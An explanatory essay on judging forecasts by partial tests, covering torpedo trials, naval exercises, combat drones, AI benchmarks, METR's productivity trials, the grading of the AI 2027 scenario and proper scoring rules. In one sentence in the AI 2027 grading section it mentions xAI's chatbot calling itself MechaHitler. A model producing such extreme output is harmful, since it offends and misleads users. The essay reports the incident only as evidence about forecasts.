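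Each fault hid the next, because a torpedo that passed far below a ship did not test its exploder. In 1942 Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in the Pacific, tested the torpedo's depth on his own initiative, at some risk to his career, according to the Naval Submarine League. The Bureau confirmed the ten-foot error that August. With the depth corrected, many torpedoes exploded too early, and in July 1943 the commander of the Pacific Fleet ordered his submarines and destroyers to switch off the magnetic feature. Crews then relied on direct hits, which often failed because the impact jammed the firing pin. That month the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a Japanese tanker and claimed 12 hits, but only its first two salvoes produced explosions.

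Submariners at Pearl Harbor reproduced the fault by firing torpedoes into a cliff and dropping warheads onto steel plates. According to NavWeaps, the Navy had a remedy by September 1943, 21 months after the United States entered the war. The Navy could have run the cliff test before the war, but it avoided destructive tests, partly to save money (the similar Mark 15 cost about $10,000 each). The station that developed the exploder also tested it, and secrecy kept the exploder away from the crews who might have found its faults.

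### The US Navy's fleet problems

The same navy tested its aircraft carriers much better. In its "fleet problems", large exercises held between the wars, two fleets fought each other under commanders who could largely choose their own plans. Walker Mills, writing for the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), notes that the Navy often designed these exercises so that the side representing the United States was outnumbered and likely to lose.

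The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* describes the exercise of January 1929, the first to test a carrier operating away from the main fleet. The Black force had to disable the Panama Canal, and the Blue force had to defend it. Blue's commander correctly guessed that Black would attack from the air, and spread out his ships to find the enemy at least two days before it came within range. Black was short of fuel for its destroyers, so Rear Admiral Joseph Reeves took the carrier *Saratoga* on a wide detour with one cruiser. Before dawn on 26 January, 140 miles from the canal, *Saratoga* began launching about 70 aircraft. They surprised the defenders, and the umpires ruled that they had destroyed two sets of locks.

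The exercise also produced evidence against the carriers. Blue's battleships found *Saratoga* after the launch and "sank" it, and a submarine soon did the same. Black's battleships had caught the other carrier, *Lexington*, the day before. The umpires should have counted it as sunk but ruled it only damaged, to keep it in the exercise. Admiral William Pratt, who commanded Black, thought such a decisive strike was worth losing a carrier. The fleet's commander, Henry Wiley, worried about the danger to the carriers. The Navy used both lessons when it developed the carrier forces that later fought in the Pacific.

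These exercises could fail, and they had opponents who adapted. The umpires were naval officers, but each fleet had an interest in disputing the other's successes. Nobody dropped a real bomb on a lock, so the umpires had to estimate the damage. Fleet Problem IX was a good test of whether carriers could reach a defended target and how easily an enemy could find them, but it could not test whether the carriers' bombs would destroy the target or whether losing the canal would change a war.

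According to a less favourable account published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the fleet exercises of the period stayed focused on a decisive battle between battleships, with carriers serving mainly as scouts. So the exercises only partly changed the Navy's thinking, though they had quicker effects on narrower questions. For example, when older submarines could not keep up with the battleships, the Navy developed larger and faster ones.

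### Drones from Nagorno-Karabakh to Ukraine

Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in and around Nagorno-Karabakh in a 44-day war in autumn 2020. It destroyed tanks, artillery and air defences with Turkish TB2 drones and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving onto a target. *The Washington Post* reported that the drones had "owned the battlefield" and shown the future of warfare, and many commentators concluded that tanks were obsolete.

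The 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war was a harder test of drones than an exercise, because both sides used live weapons and Azerbaijan could have lost. But Armenia's air defences were mostly old Soviet systems designed to shoot down larger and faster aircraft, and 44 days gave it little time to adapt. Much of the public evidence was videos of hits that Azerbaijan chose to release. Independent analysts used the videos to count destroyed vehicles, but even a careful count would credit drones with too large a share, because drones film their hits and howitzers don't. Azerbaijani infantry also had to take the hilltop town of Shusha in close fighting before Armenia accepted defeat.

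Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli and colleagues gave the fullest sceptical reply in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022). They used the fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh to test three common claims: that drones favour the attacker, help weak states against strong ones, and remove the need for close combat. They found little support for any of them. They describe air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which drones are vulnerable to competent air defences and jamming, and need support from other forces. A side that has not mastered this contest, they argue, loses heavily whatever aircraft its enemy flies, and they give Armenia as an example.

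Ukraine then provided a much longer test against a stronger opponent. TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles and air defences in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion. Once Russia had organised its air defences, Ukraine largely stopped using TB2s for strikes near the front, as the sceptics would have expected. But both armies then turned to small drones that cost a few hundred dollars each, and Ukraine was making more than a million a year by 2024. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that such drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. They also reported that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones never reached their targets. Both sides responded to jamming with drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable,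 which can't be jammed, and then responded to those with more nets and with drones that hunt other drones.

Drones have mattered much more in Ukraine than the sceptics of 2022 expected, but they have not been decisive. In February 2026, four years after the invasion began, Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine and neither side had won. Drones have also made it very dangerous to move in the open near the front, which mostly helps the defender, whereas in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 they seemed to help the attacker. That earlier war tested whether drones worked and what they could do to a poorly defended army. It left largely untested whether an opponent could offset them, which proved to be the most important question in Ukraine.

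### Benchmark scores

The most common partial test of AI is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. A model can clearly fail a benchmark, and anyone with access can repeat the test on the next model. When a computer marks the answers, the marking doesn't depend on a person who may have a stake in the result, but developers still choose which scores to publish and may train their models on similar problems.

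Benchmarks are weakest at matching real use. METR (2026) says they favour tasks that are easy to grade and often overstate what models can do in practice. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) adds that the tasks are usually self-contained, so a model needs little knowledge of the larger project. In the paper's early results, AI agents using a 2025 model could often write the core of a software change correctly, but they typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. The people who ran the project would therefore have sent back work that passed an automatic check of the core.

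A benchmark tests the first link, whether the technology works, for one kind of task. It doesn't test whether people will use the model or what will happen if they do. Scores on FrontierMath rose steeply, and faster than most forecasters expected, which is strong evidence about what models can do in mathematics but much weaker evidence about what they can do in office work. Most benchmarks also have no adversary, which hardly matters for a forecast about repairing software but matters a great deal for one about war.

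### Whole projects in the Remote Labor Index

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues designed the *Remote Labor Index* (2025) to be closer to paid work. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, in fields such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. An AI agent gets the same brief and files the freelancer got. Human evaluators compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The agent's score is the share of projects that meet this standard.

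In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, although leading models were already doing well on many benchmarks. The low score showed that those benchmarks left out much of what a paid job involves. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. That was roughly double the score of two other recent models, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which both scored about 21% according to Anthropic's announcement.

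The index also tests whether the technology works, but on whole jobs. Every system failed nearly all the projects at first, and one later passed two-fifths of them, which is good evidence of real improvement. The projects are still tidier than much freelance work, because the brief is complete at the start and no client changes their mind halfway through.

The index doesn't measure deployment. At 41%, a client who gave every project to the AI would get work below the professional's standard about six times in ten, and would have to check every project to find the failures. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the job, the client may keep hiring people. Use could grow slowly while the score rises from 2.5% to 41%, then much faster once clients can accept most results after a quick check. An assessor could test deployment by counting how many clients now buy such work from an AI.

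### METR's trials with software developers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to find out whether AI made experienced programmers faster. Becker and Rush's team recruited 16 developers, who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that job. If they could, they were free to choose any tool or none. METR measured the effect as:

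change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers forecast a change of −24%. After the trial they thought it had been −20%. The measured change was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 with it, and the developers believed it had taken about 80. Experts in economics and machine learning did worse still, predicting −39% and −38%. (The raw difference was +34%, but the coin toss had given AI slightly harder jobs, and the researchers corrected for this.)

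Screen recordings and interviews suggested several reasons. The developers already knew their code very well, and AI did poorly in projects that averaged over a million lines. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent time checking and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might still save plenty of time on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon save time even on the projects in the study.

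This was an unusually good partial test because AI could fail it, and did, though nearly everyone involved expected otherwise. The work was real, and other developers usually reviewed it before it went into the project. The developers reported their own times, but they thought AI was helping them, so any bias in their reports would probably have made the slowdown look smaller.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut their pay from $150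 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

This problem can affect trials of any successful technology. Once people depend on it, few will agree to work without it, and those who do are often the ones it helps least. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and trials in which it sets the tasks itself.

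It has also tried cheaper methods. The table gives the results as uplift, the multiple by which AI speeds up people's work. An uplift of 2 means they finish the same work in half the time.

| METR's evidence | Period | People | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | February–June 2025 | 16 developers | 0.84 |
| Second trial, new developers | From August 2025 | 47 developers | 1.04 |
| Second trial, returning developers | From August 2025 | 10 developers | 1.22 |
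| AI's estimates from records of AI-assisted work | January 2026 | 7 METR staff | 1.5 to 13 |
| Survey, self-reported speed | February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | 3 |

The figures increase down the table partly because AI tools improved and partly because the methods became less strict. In the January study, METR (2026) used an AI model to guess how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and included only tasks for which staff had chosen to use AI. The survey relied on people's own impressions, which had been wrong by about 40 percentage points in the first trial. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in the survey.

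METR also asked how much more valuable people's work had become, and the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value differ because AI changes what people choose to do. With AI, a researcher might build an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of a day, but without AI they would not have built it at all. Value is harder to judge than speed, but it is more relevant to a forecast about the economy or the pace of research.

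These studies test part of the fourth link in the chain, whether a working tool that people already use has the stated effect. They measure individual tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether a company produces more. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied company output, using records from more than 700 software companies up to March 2026. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that after companies introduced AI agents, they wrote 30% more lines of code but did not release significantly more software. The time between submitting a change and adding it to the product rose by 49%, because people still did most of the checking. The agents were not assigned to companies at random, so other differences could explain some of this, but it fits METR's finding that speed on a task can exaggerate the value of the result.

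The companies that build AI are also its first users, and they may be different. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

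## Grading an AI scenario by its early dates

In April 2025 a small research group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In the story, AI agents are clumsy in 2025, speed up OpenBrain's research in 2026 and take over its programming in early 2027. They then design successively better AI, and OpenBrain has superintelligence by the end of 2027. The authors call the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence the takeoff.

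Nobody can test that ending yet, but the story also contains many dated details about 2025 and 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, uses them in four steps: write a detailed scenario, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and if they are, estimate how fast they are moving and shift the remaining dates to match. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

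pace = time the scenario allowed / time events took

If an event the scenario places six months after publication takes eight months, progress is at 75% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, an event placed 24 months after publication would take 32 months.

A pace below 100% doesn't necessarily count against the authors. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post by one of them, explains that Kokotajlo's median date for the takeoff moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors expected a later date, and the post suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". In the story, the takeoff begins 21 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median was a year later, at 33 months, so it implied a pace of 21/33, or about 64%, from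 the start.

### The February 2026 grading

Ten months after publication, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared 15 numerical predictions with the results and put the overall pace at about 65%. The main results outside computing power were:

| Measure | AI 2027 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
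| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Coding time horizon | Rising along a published curve | 66% of the curve's pace, or 104% after correcting an error in it |
| Research uplift | 1.9 by the end of 2026 | About 17% of the predicted pace |

The SWE-bench result was worse than it looks, because the best score was already 72% when the scenario appeared and rose by only 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13.

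A coding time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The horizon depends heavily on that rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The grading used the 80% horizon. METR, which measures these horizons, had just revised its method and enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 (METR 2026).

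The time horizon has two scores because the graph published in April 2025 contained a mistake. Progress was running at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model, which the graph was supposed to show. The corrected curve is probably the better test of whether the forecasters understood AI, but readers who planned around the published one got a forecast that was too fast.

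The score for research uplift is also open to dispute. The authors came to think that AI had helped researchers less in early 2025 than they first thought. By the end of 2025, they put uplift at about the scenario's starting level, so hardly any of the predicted rise had happened. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo argued that uplift had risen about as fast as the scenario predicted, but from a lower starting point.

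To turn 65% into new dates, we divide the number of months from publication to each event in the story by 0.65. The takeoff ran from month 21 to month 33, so it would now run from month 32 to month 51. That moves it from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors also expected computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly in future. With that adjustment, their separate mathematical model gave a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

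### Who chooses the weights

Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median 84%. The authors preferred to average within each category first, which gave 58–66%, because they are most uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Their reason is sensible, and the method made their own forecast look worse. But by the same division, the choice of method moves the projected end of the takeoff by about a year.

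| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 84% (median prediction) | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75% (mean prediction) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% (average by category) | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 17% (research uplift alone) | July 2035 | June 2041 |

The last row is there because the critic at Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast. In the scenario, the takeoff happens because AI speeds up AI research, whereas a company can build data centres and raise money at the predicted pace without that feedback. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland replied that uplift was the one measure they could not observe directly, and that revenue, which reflects real use, had since moved ahead of the scenario. The critic accepted their correction about the 17% figure. The last row should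 therefore not be read as a forecast, but the critic's point about relevance still holds, and the quantity that matters most to the ending had the worst data.

The authors also grade themselves, and some grades need judgement. They marked the story's description of how companies write down rules for their models as correct, though they admitted it was already true when they published. They expected no new incidents of extreme chatbot behaviour unless users provoked them, and weren't sure how to count xAI's chatbot calling itself MechaHitler. They also recorded clear misses, such as OpenBrain's lead over its rivals, which is three to nine months in the story, while the real gap between the top American companies was two months at most.

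Outsiders have reached broadly similar results. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, found that everything the scenario had predicted for August had essentially happened by the end of September, and described progress as roughly one month behind. A delay of one month in six is a pace of about 83%. An independent online tracker lists 53 predictions and marks 9 as not yet testable and 27 of the other 44 (61%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. This count can't be used to shift the scenario's dates, because it doesn't distinguish a prediction that came true a month late from one that failed completely.

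### Forecasts that lengthened and then shortened

The authors' forecasts, which mostly concern two milestones, moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The first is an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

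| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the change in April. New models had kept up the fast growth in time horizons, and Kokotajlo now thought horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. One new model, Claude Opus 4.6, also impressed him so much that he cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

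In August the group added a method that starts from coding uplift and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the level needed for an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. If uplift was really 1.2, about what METR measured for the returning developers in its second trial, the date moves to May 2029. The poor uplift data therefore affect the date less than one might fear, provided the growth rate is right, but that rate comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's own staff.

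The group also put the overall pace at 70–90% in August, up from about 65%. Part of the rise may come from the AI Futures Project dropping its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor SWE-bench result, and some old predictions about computing power. The new figure therefore isn't directly comparable with the old one, though dropping predictions whose dates have passed makes sense for measuring current speed.

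The worst numerical miss in August was public concern about AI, which hardly rose in one survey. The story's mid-2026 chapter also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, but the authors saw no sign of this. They were nearly right about the technical gap, predicting that Chinese models would be six months behind when one index put the gap at about seven. Dubach's review of *Situational Awareness* found a similar split between technical and political forecasts.

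### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The November change came mainly from the study in which METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

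thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the findings at length. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR, whose estimate of a doubling took March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

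The result depends on how one analyses the scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. METR warned that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

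Readers can check little of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the details could give others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR takes no payment from Anthropic but needs the company's permission to do such work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR's independence for this reason. Still, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so the study could have found little.

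### What the scenario's authors concluded

Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

They first estimated how much of the acceleration was due to AI. If progress is 90% faster and AI causes four-fifths of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. AI's contribution reaches that level five months later in the scenario, so reality was ahead of the scenario on this measure. At the bottom of METR's range, with the same share due to AI, AI alone would make progress only 1.24 times as fast.

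In August, at a pace of 75%, the world had reached roughly April 2026 in the scenario. In November, it was judged to be five months ahead, which put it at April 2027. Nobody thinks AI advanced that far in three months. The August figure averaged many measures, while the November figure used only AI's contribution to research speed, which had been among the measures furthest behind in August. METR's visit had since given the authors a much better look at that contribution. A single pace for the whole scenario can therefore hide large differences between measures, and the resulting date depends on which measure an assessor thinks drives the rest.

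Several simple extrapolations supported the new date. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave the second half of 2027, Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027, and the uplift that staff reported gave mid-2028. Nearly all the data behind these estimates comes from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

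Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the authors' mathematical model had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. In one analysis, the authors kept only the model runs that matched METR's result, which gave a median of February 2027. This treats METR's estimate as correct. Suppose instead that a study like METR's would report such a figure 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were not. The study would then raise the probability from 4% to only 25%. But 4% may have been too low to begin with. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing such a speed-up for months and that forecasters should already have taken it into account. He still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

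### Another explanation for the speed-up

The blogger nostalgebraist makes the most specific objection to METR's reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then, but its speed roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistants for OpenAI's speedup, because the assistants were not yet good enough, so Anthropic's may be the result of the same advance in training a year later.

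Other evidence gives this some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers also fits, because their earlier trend already includes OpenAI's jump. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, though it believes AI explains most of the acceleration now. If Anthropic has had a one-off improvement in training, its new rate should stay roughly constant, but if AI is driving the change, the rate should rise again as the models improve.

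dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, replotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also matched the data well. That is still a large acceleration, but the chart has too few models to reliably distinguish a jump from a steeper slope.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The scenario's central curve for time horizon reaches about three working weeks at 80% success by the end of 2026, whereas METR's result in May was 3.1 hours. Most of the predicted growth therefore falls in the range where test tasks are scarce and measurements are least certain.

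### From faster research to superintelligence

Even a perfect score on the early dates would leave the ending largely untested. One reader at Second Thoughts described AI 2027 as two stories, one of normal progress until early 2027 and one of enormous change after that, and pointed out that the first does not imply the second. The blog's author had written that the predictions of the explosive and gradual views of AI "do not diverge" until very strong AI exists. Lifland objected that some evidence should appear earlier, though it would need careful interpretation, and the author changed the wording to say that the views do not diverge much. If they don't, a good match in 2025 and 2026 is strong evidence against the view that AI would stall, but only weak evidence against the view that it will progress steadily without an explosion.

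METR's study bears more directly on the scenario's ending, because it looks for the feedback that is supposed to cause that ending. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the study strongly supports the claim that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately supports the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

The second conclusion requires a loop with three stages. Better AI has to supply more research labour, the extra labour has to produce more research even if computing power stays fixed, and that research has to produce better AI. Davidson found the first stage much stronger than expected. A doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views of the second stage, but researchers could still run short of computers for their experiments later. Some recent progress came from AI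 becoming easier to improve, which slightly supports the third stage. An explosion therefore looks more likely than it did before METR's study, but Davidson considers it far from inevitable.

Kokotajlo's earlier record has the same gap. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the next five years. It correctly anticipated models that reason in steps, training runs costing $100 million and American limits on exports of AI chips. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that it overestimated AI propaganda. The record is impressive for one essay, although people remember the essay partly because it did well. But it extended ordinary progress and stopped before any takeoff. Kokotajlo has called AI 2027 the more speculative of the two because it follows ordinary trends for about two years and then has to describe a takeoff, which nobody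 has seen.

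## Scoring probabilities before the outcome is known

An assessor can grade AI 2027 early because it contains dozens of dated predictions. Many other forecasts consist of a single probability, such as a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2040. Nobody can mark that forecast right or wrong in 2026, but assessors can still score it, and some methods never use the outcome.

Methods for scoring probabilities before the outcome is known build on proper scoring rules. A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number, and it is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to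 what happened. A perfect log score is zero, and worse ones are negative.

The table shows the expected penalty for reporting various probabilities, for someone who believes the event has a 70% chance. In the last column, the penalty is the plain difference between the reported probability and the outcome.

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Expected plain difference |
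|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | Minus infinity | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening gets the best expected Brier and log scores by reporting 70%. Scoring by the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome isn't proper, because the same forecaster would expect a better score by claiming to be certain.

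The two proper rules differ most on unlikely events. If an event happens, someone who gave it 1% and someone who gave it 0.01% get almost the same Brier score (0.98 and 1.00), but their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. The log score is therefore better for comparing small probabilities of very large effects, but it is harder to apply to vague answers. Lindsay's "approximately zero" for AGI, for example, could mean either 1% or 0.01%.

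### When nothing has happened yet

A forecast of when something will happen spreads probability over many dates. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show how to score such a forecast at a cut-off date set in advance. If the event has not happened by then, the assessor knows only that it will happen later, if ever. Statisticians call this outcome censored. The paper applies the method to floods and strong winds, but a technology that arrives late raises the same problem.

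The log score handles this in two parts:

- If nothing has happened by time T, the score is the log of the probability given to "later than T".
- If the event happened earlier, at time t, the score is the log of the probability density at t, meaning the probability per year around that date.

Two forecasters might both use an exponential distribution, one with a median of 3 years and the other with a median of 30. The annual hazard rate is ln 2 divided by the median, or about 0.23 for the first forecaster and 0.023 for the second.

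| | Median of 3 years | Median of 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to five quiet years | 31% | 89% |
| Score after five quiet years | −1.16 | −0.12 |
| Score if the event comes after four years | −2.39 | −3.86 |

After five quiet years, the slower forecaster leads by 1.04. If the event comes after four years, the faster forecaster wins by 1.47. These leads also measure the strength of the evidence. A lead of 1.04 means that the quiet years were 2.8 times as likely under the slower forecast (e^1.04), so an assessor who began with equal confidence in the two forecasts should now give the slower one 74%. The formula for a missing effect is based on the same reasoning.

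Scoring only the events that have already happened can rank a worse forecaster above a better one. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products that lasted six months on average. One imaginary forecaster used the best available information correctly, while another had the same information but always expected products to fail too soon. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, the second forecaster had the lower average penalty, 0.237 against 0.315. When the researchers included the surviving products and used a proper scoring rule with a six-month cut-off, the first forecaster had the lower penalty, 0.232 against 0.275. Similarly, a review of only the AI milestones already reached would favour whoever expected everything soonest.

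The method also affects what to ask forecasters for. At a cut-off in 2030, forecasters who give median dates of 2040 and 2090 receive the same score, because each date implies only that the event will probably come after 2030. To tell them apart by 2030, an assessor should ask for the date by which each sees a 10% chance of the event, or for the whole distribution. Taggart and colleagues prove that no proper method of this kind exists for average dates.

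An early lead may not last. In the simulation, a well-informed forecaster who expected failures too late scored better than a less informed but unbiased one at a six-month cut-off, but worse at a twelve-month one. Early scores also barely distinguish between forecasts that put the event decades or centuries away. After five years without the event, a forecast with a median of 300 years scores only 0.10 higher than one with a median of 30, so the evidence favours it by a factor of just 1.1. A forecaster who gives the event zero probability gets a perfect score of zero each year until the event happens, when the score falls to minus infinity.

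### The crowd as a stand-in for the truth

Before the outcome is known, an assessor can score a forecast against an estimate that is likely to be close to the truth. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a ranking of AI and human forecasters that takes many of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites. While one of these questions was open, the ranking scored each forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. Once the outcome was known, a score based on it replaced the provisional one. If a forecaster said 30% and the crowd said 40%, the provisional penalty would be 0.01. The final penalty would be 0.49 if the event happened and 0.09 if it didn't.

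This works if crowds get closer to the truth as the answer approaches, and there is some evidence that they do. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared market prices ten days apart on 3,175 ForecastBench questions that were later answered, and found that the prices' Brier score improved from 0.084 to 0.077. The market price was also hard to beat. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse, and none was demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. Some of these entries were very good. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems now forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, although the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024.

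Half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so their answers were already fairly clear. Forecasters did best relative to the market on questions priced closest to 50%. Most questions about 2040 are similarly uncertain, and it will be years before their answers become clear enough to make the crowd's forecasts more accurate.

Scoring against the crowd can also discourage honesty. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance, but expects the crowd to say 20% on the day of scoring, would expect a penalty of 0.16 for an honest answer and none for answering 20%. An honest answer gives the best expected score only if the forecaster expects the crowd to agree with them by then.

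### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a method for questions that may never get an answer. They divide forecasters with good records into two teams that don't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this could produce honest forecasts. People who have to match each other's answers without talking look for an obvious answer, called a Schelling point. If each team expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes the Schelling point.

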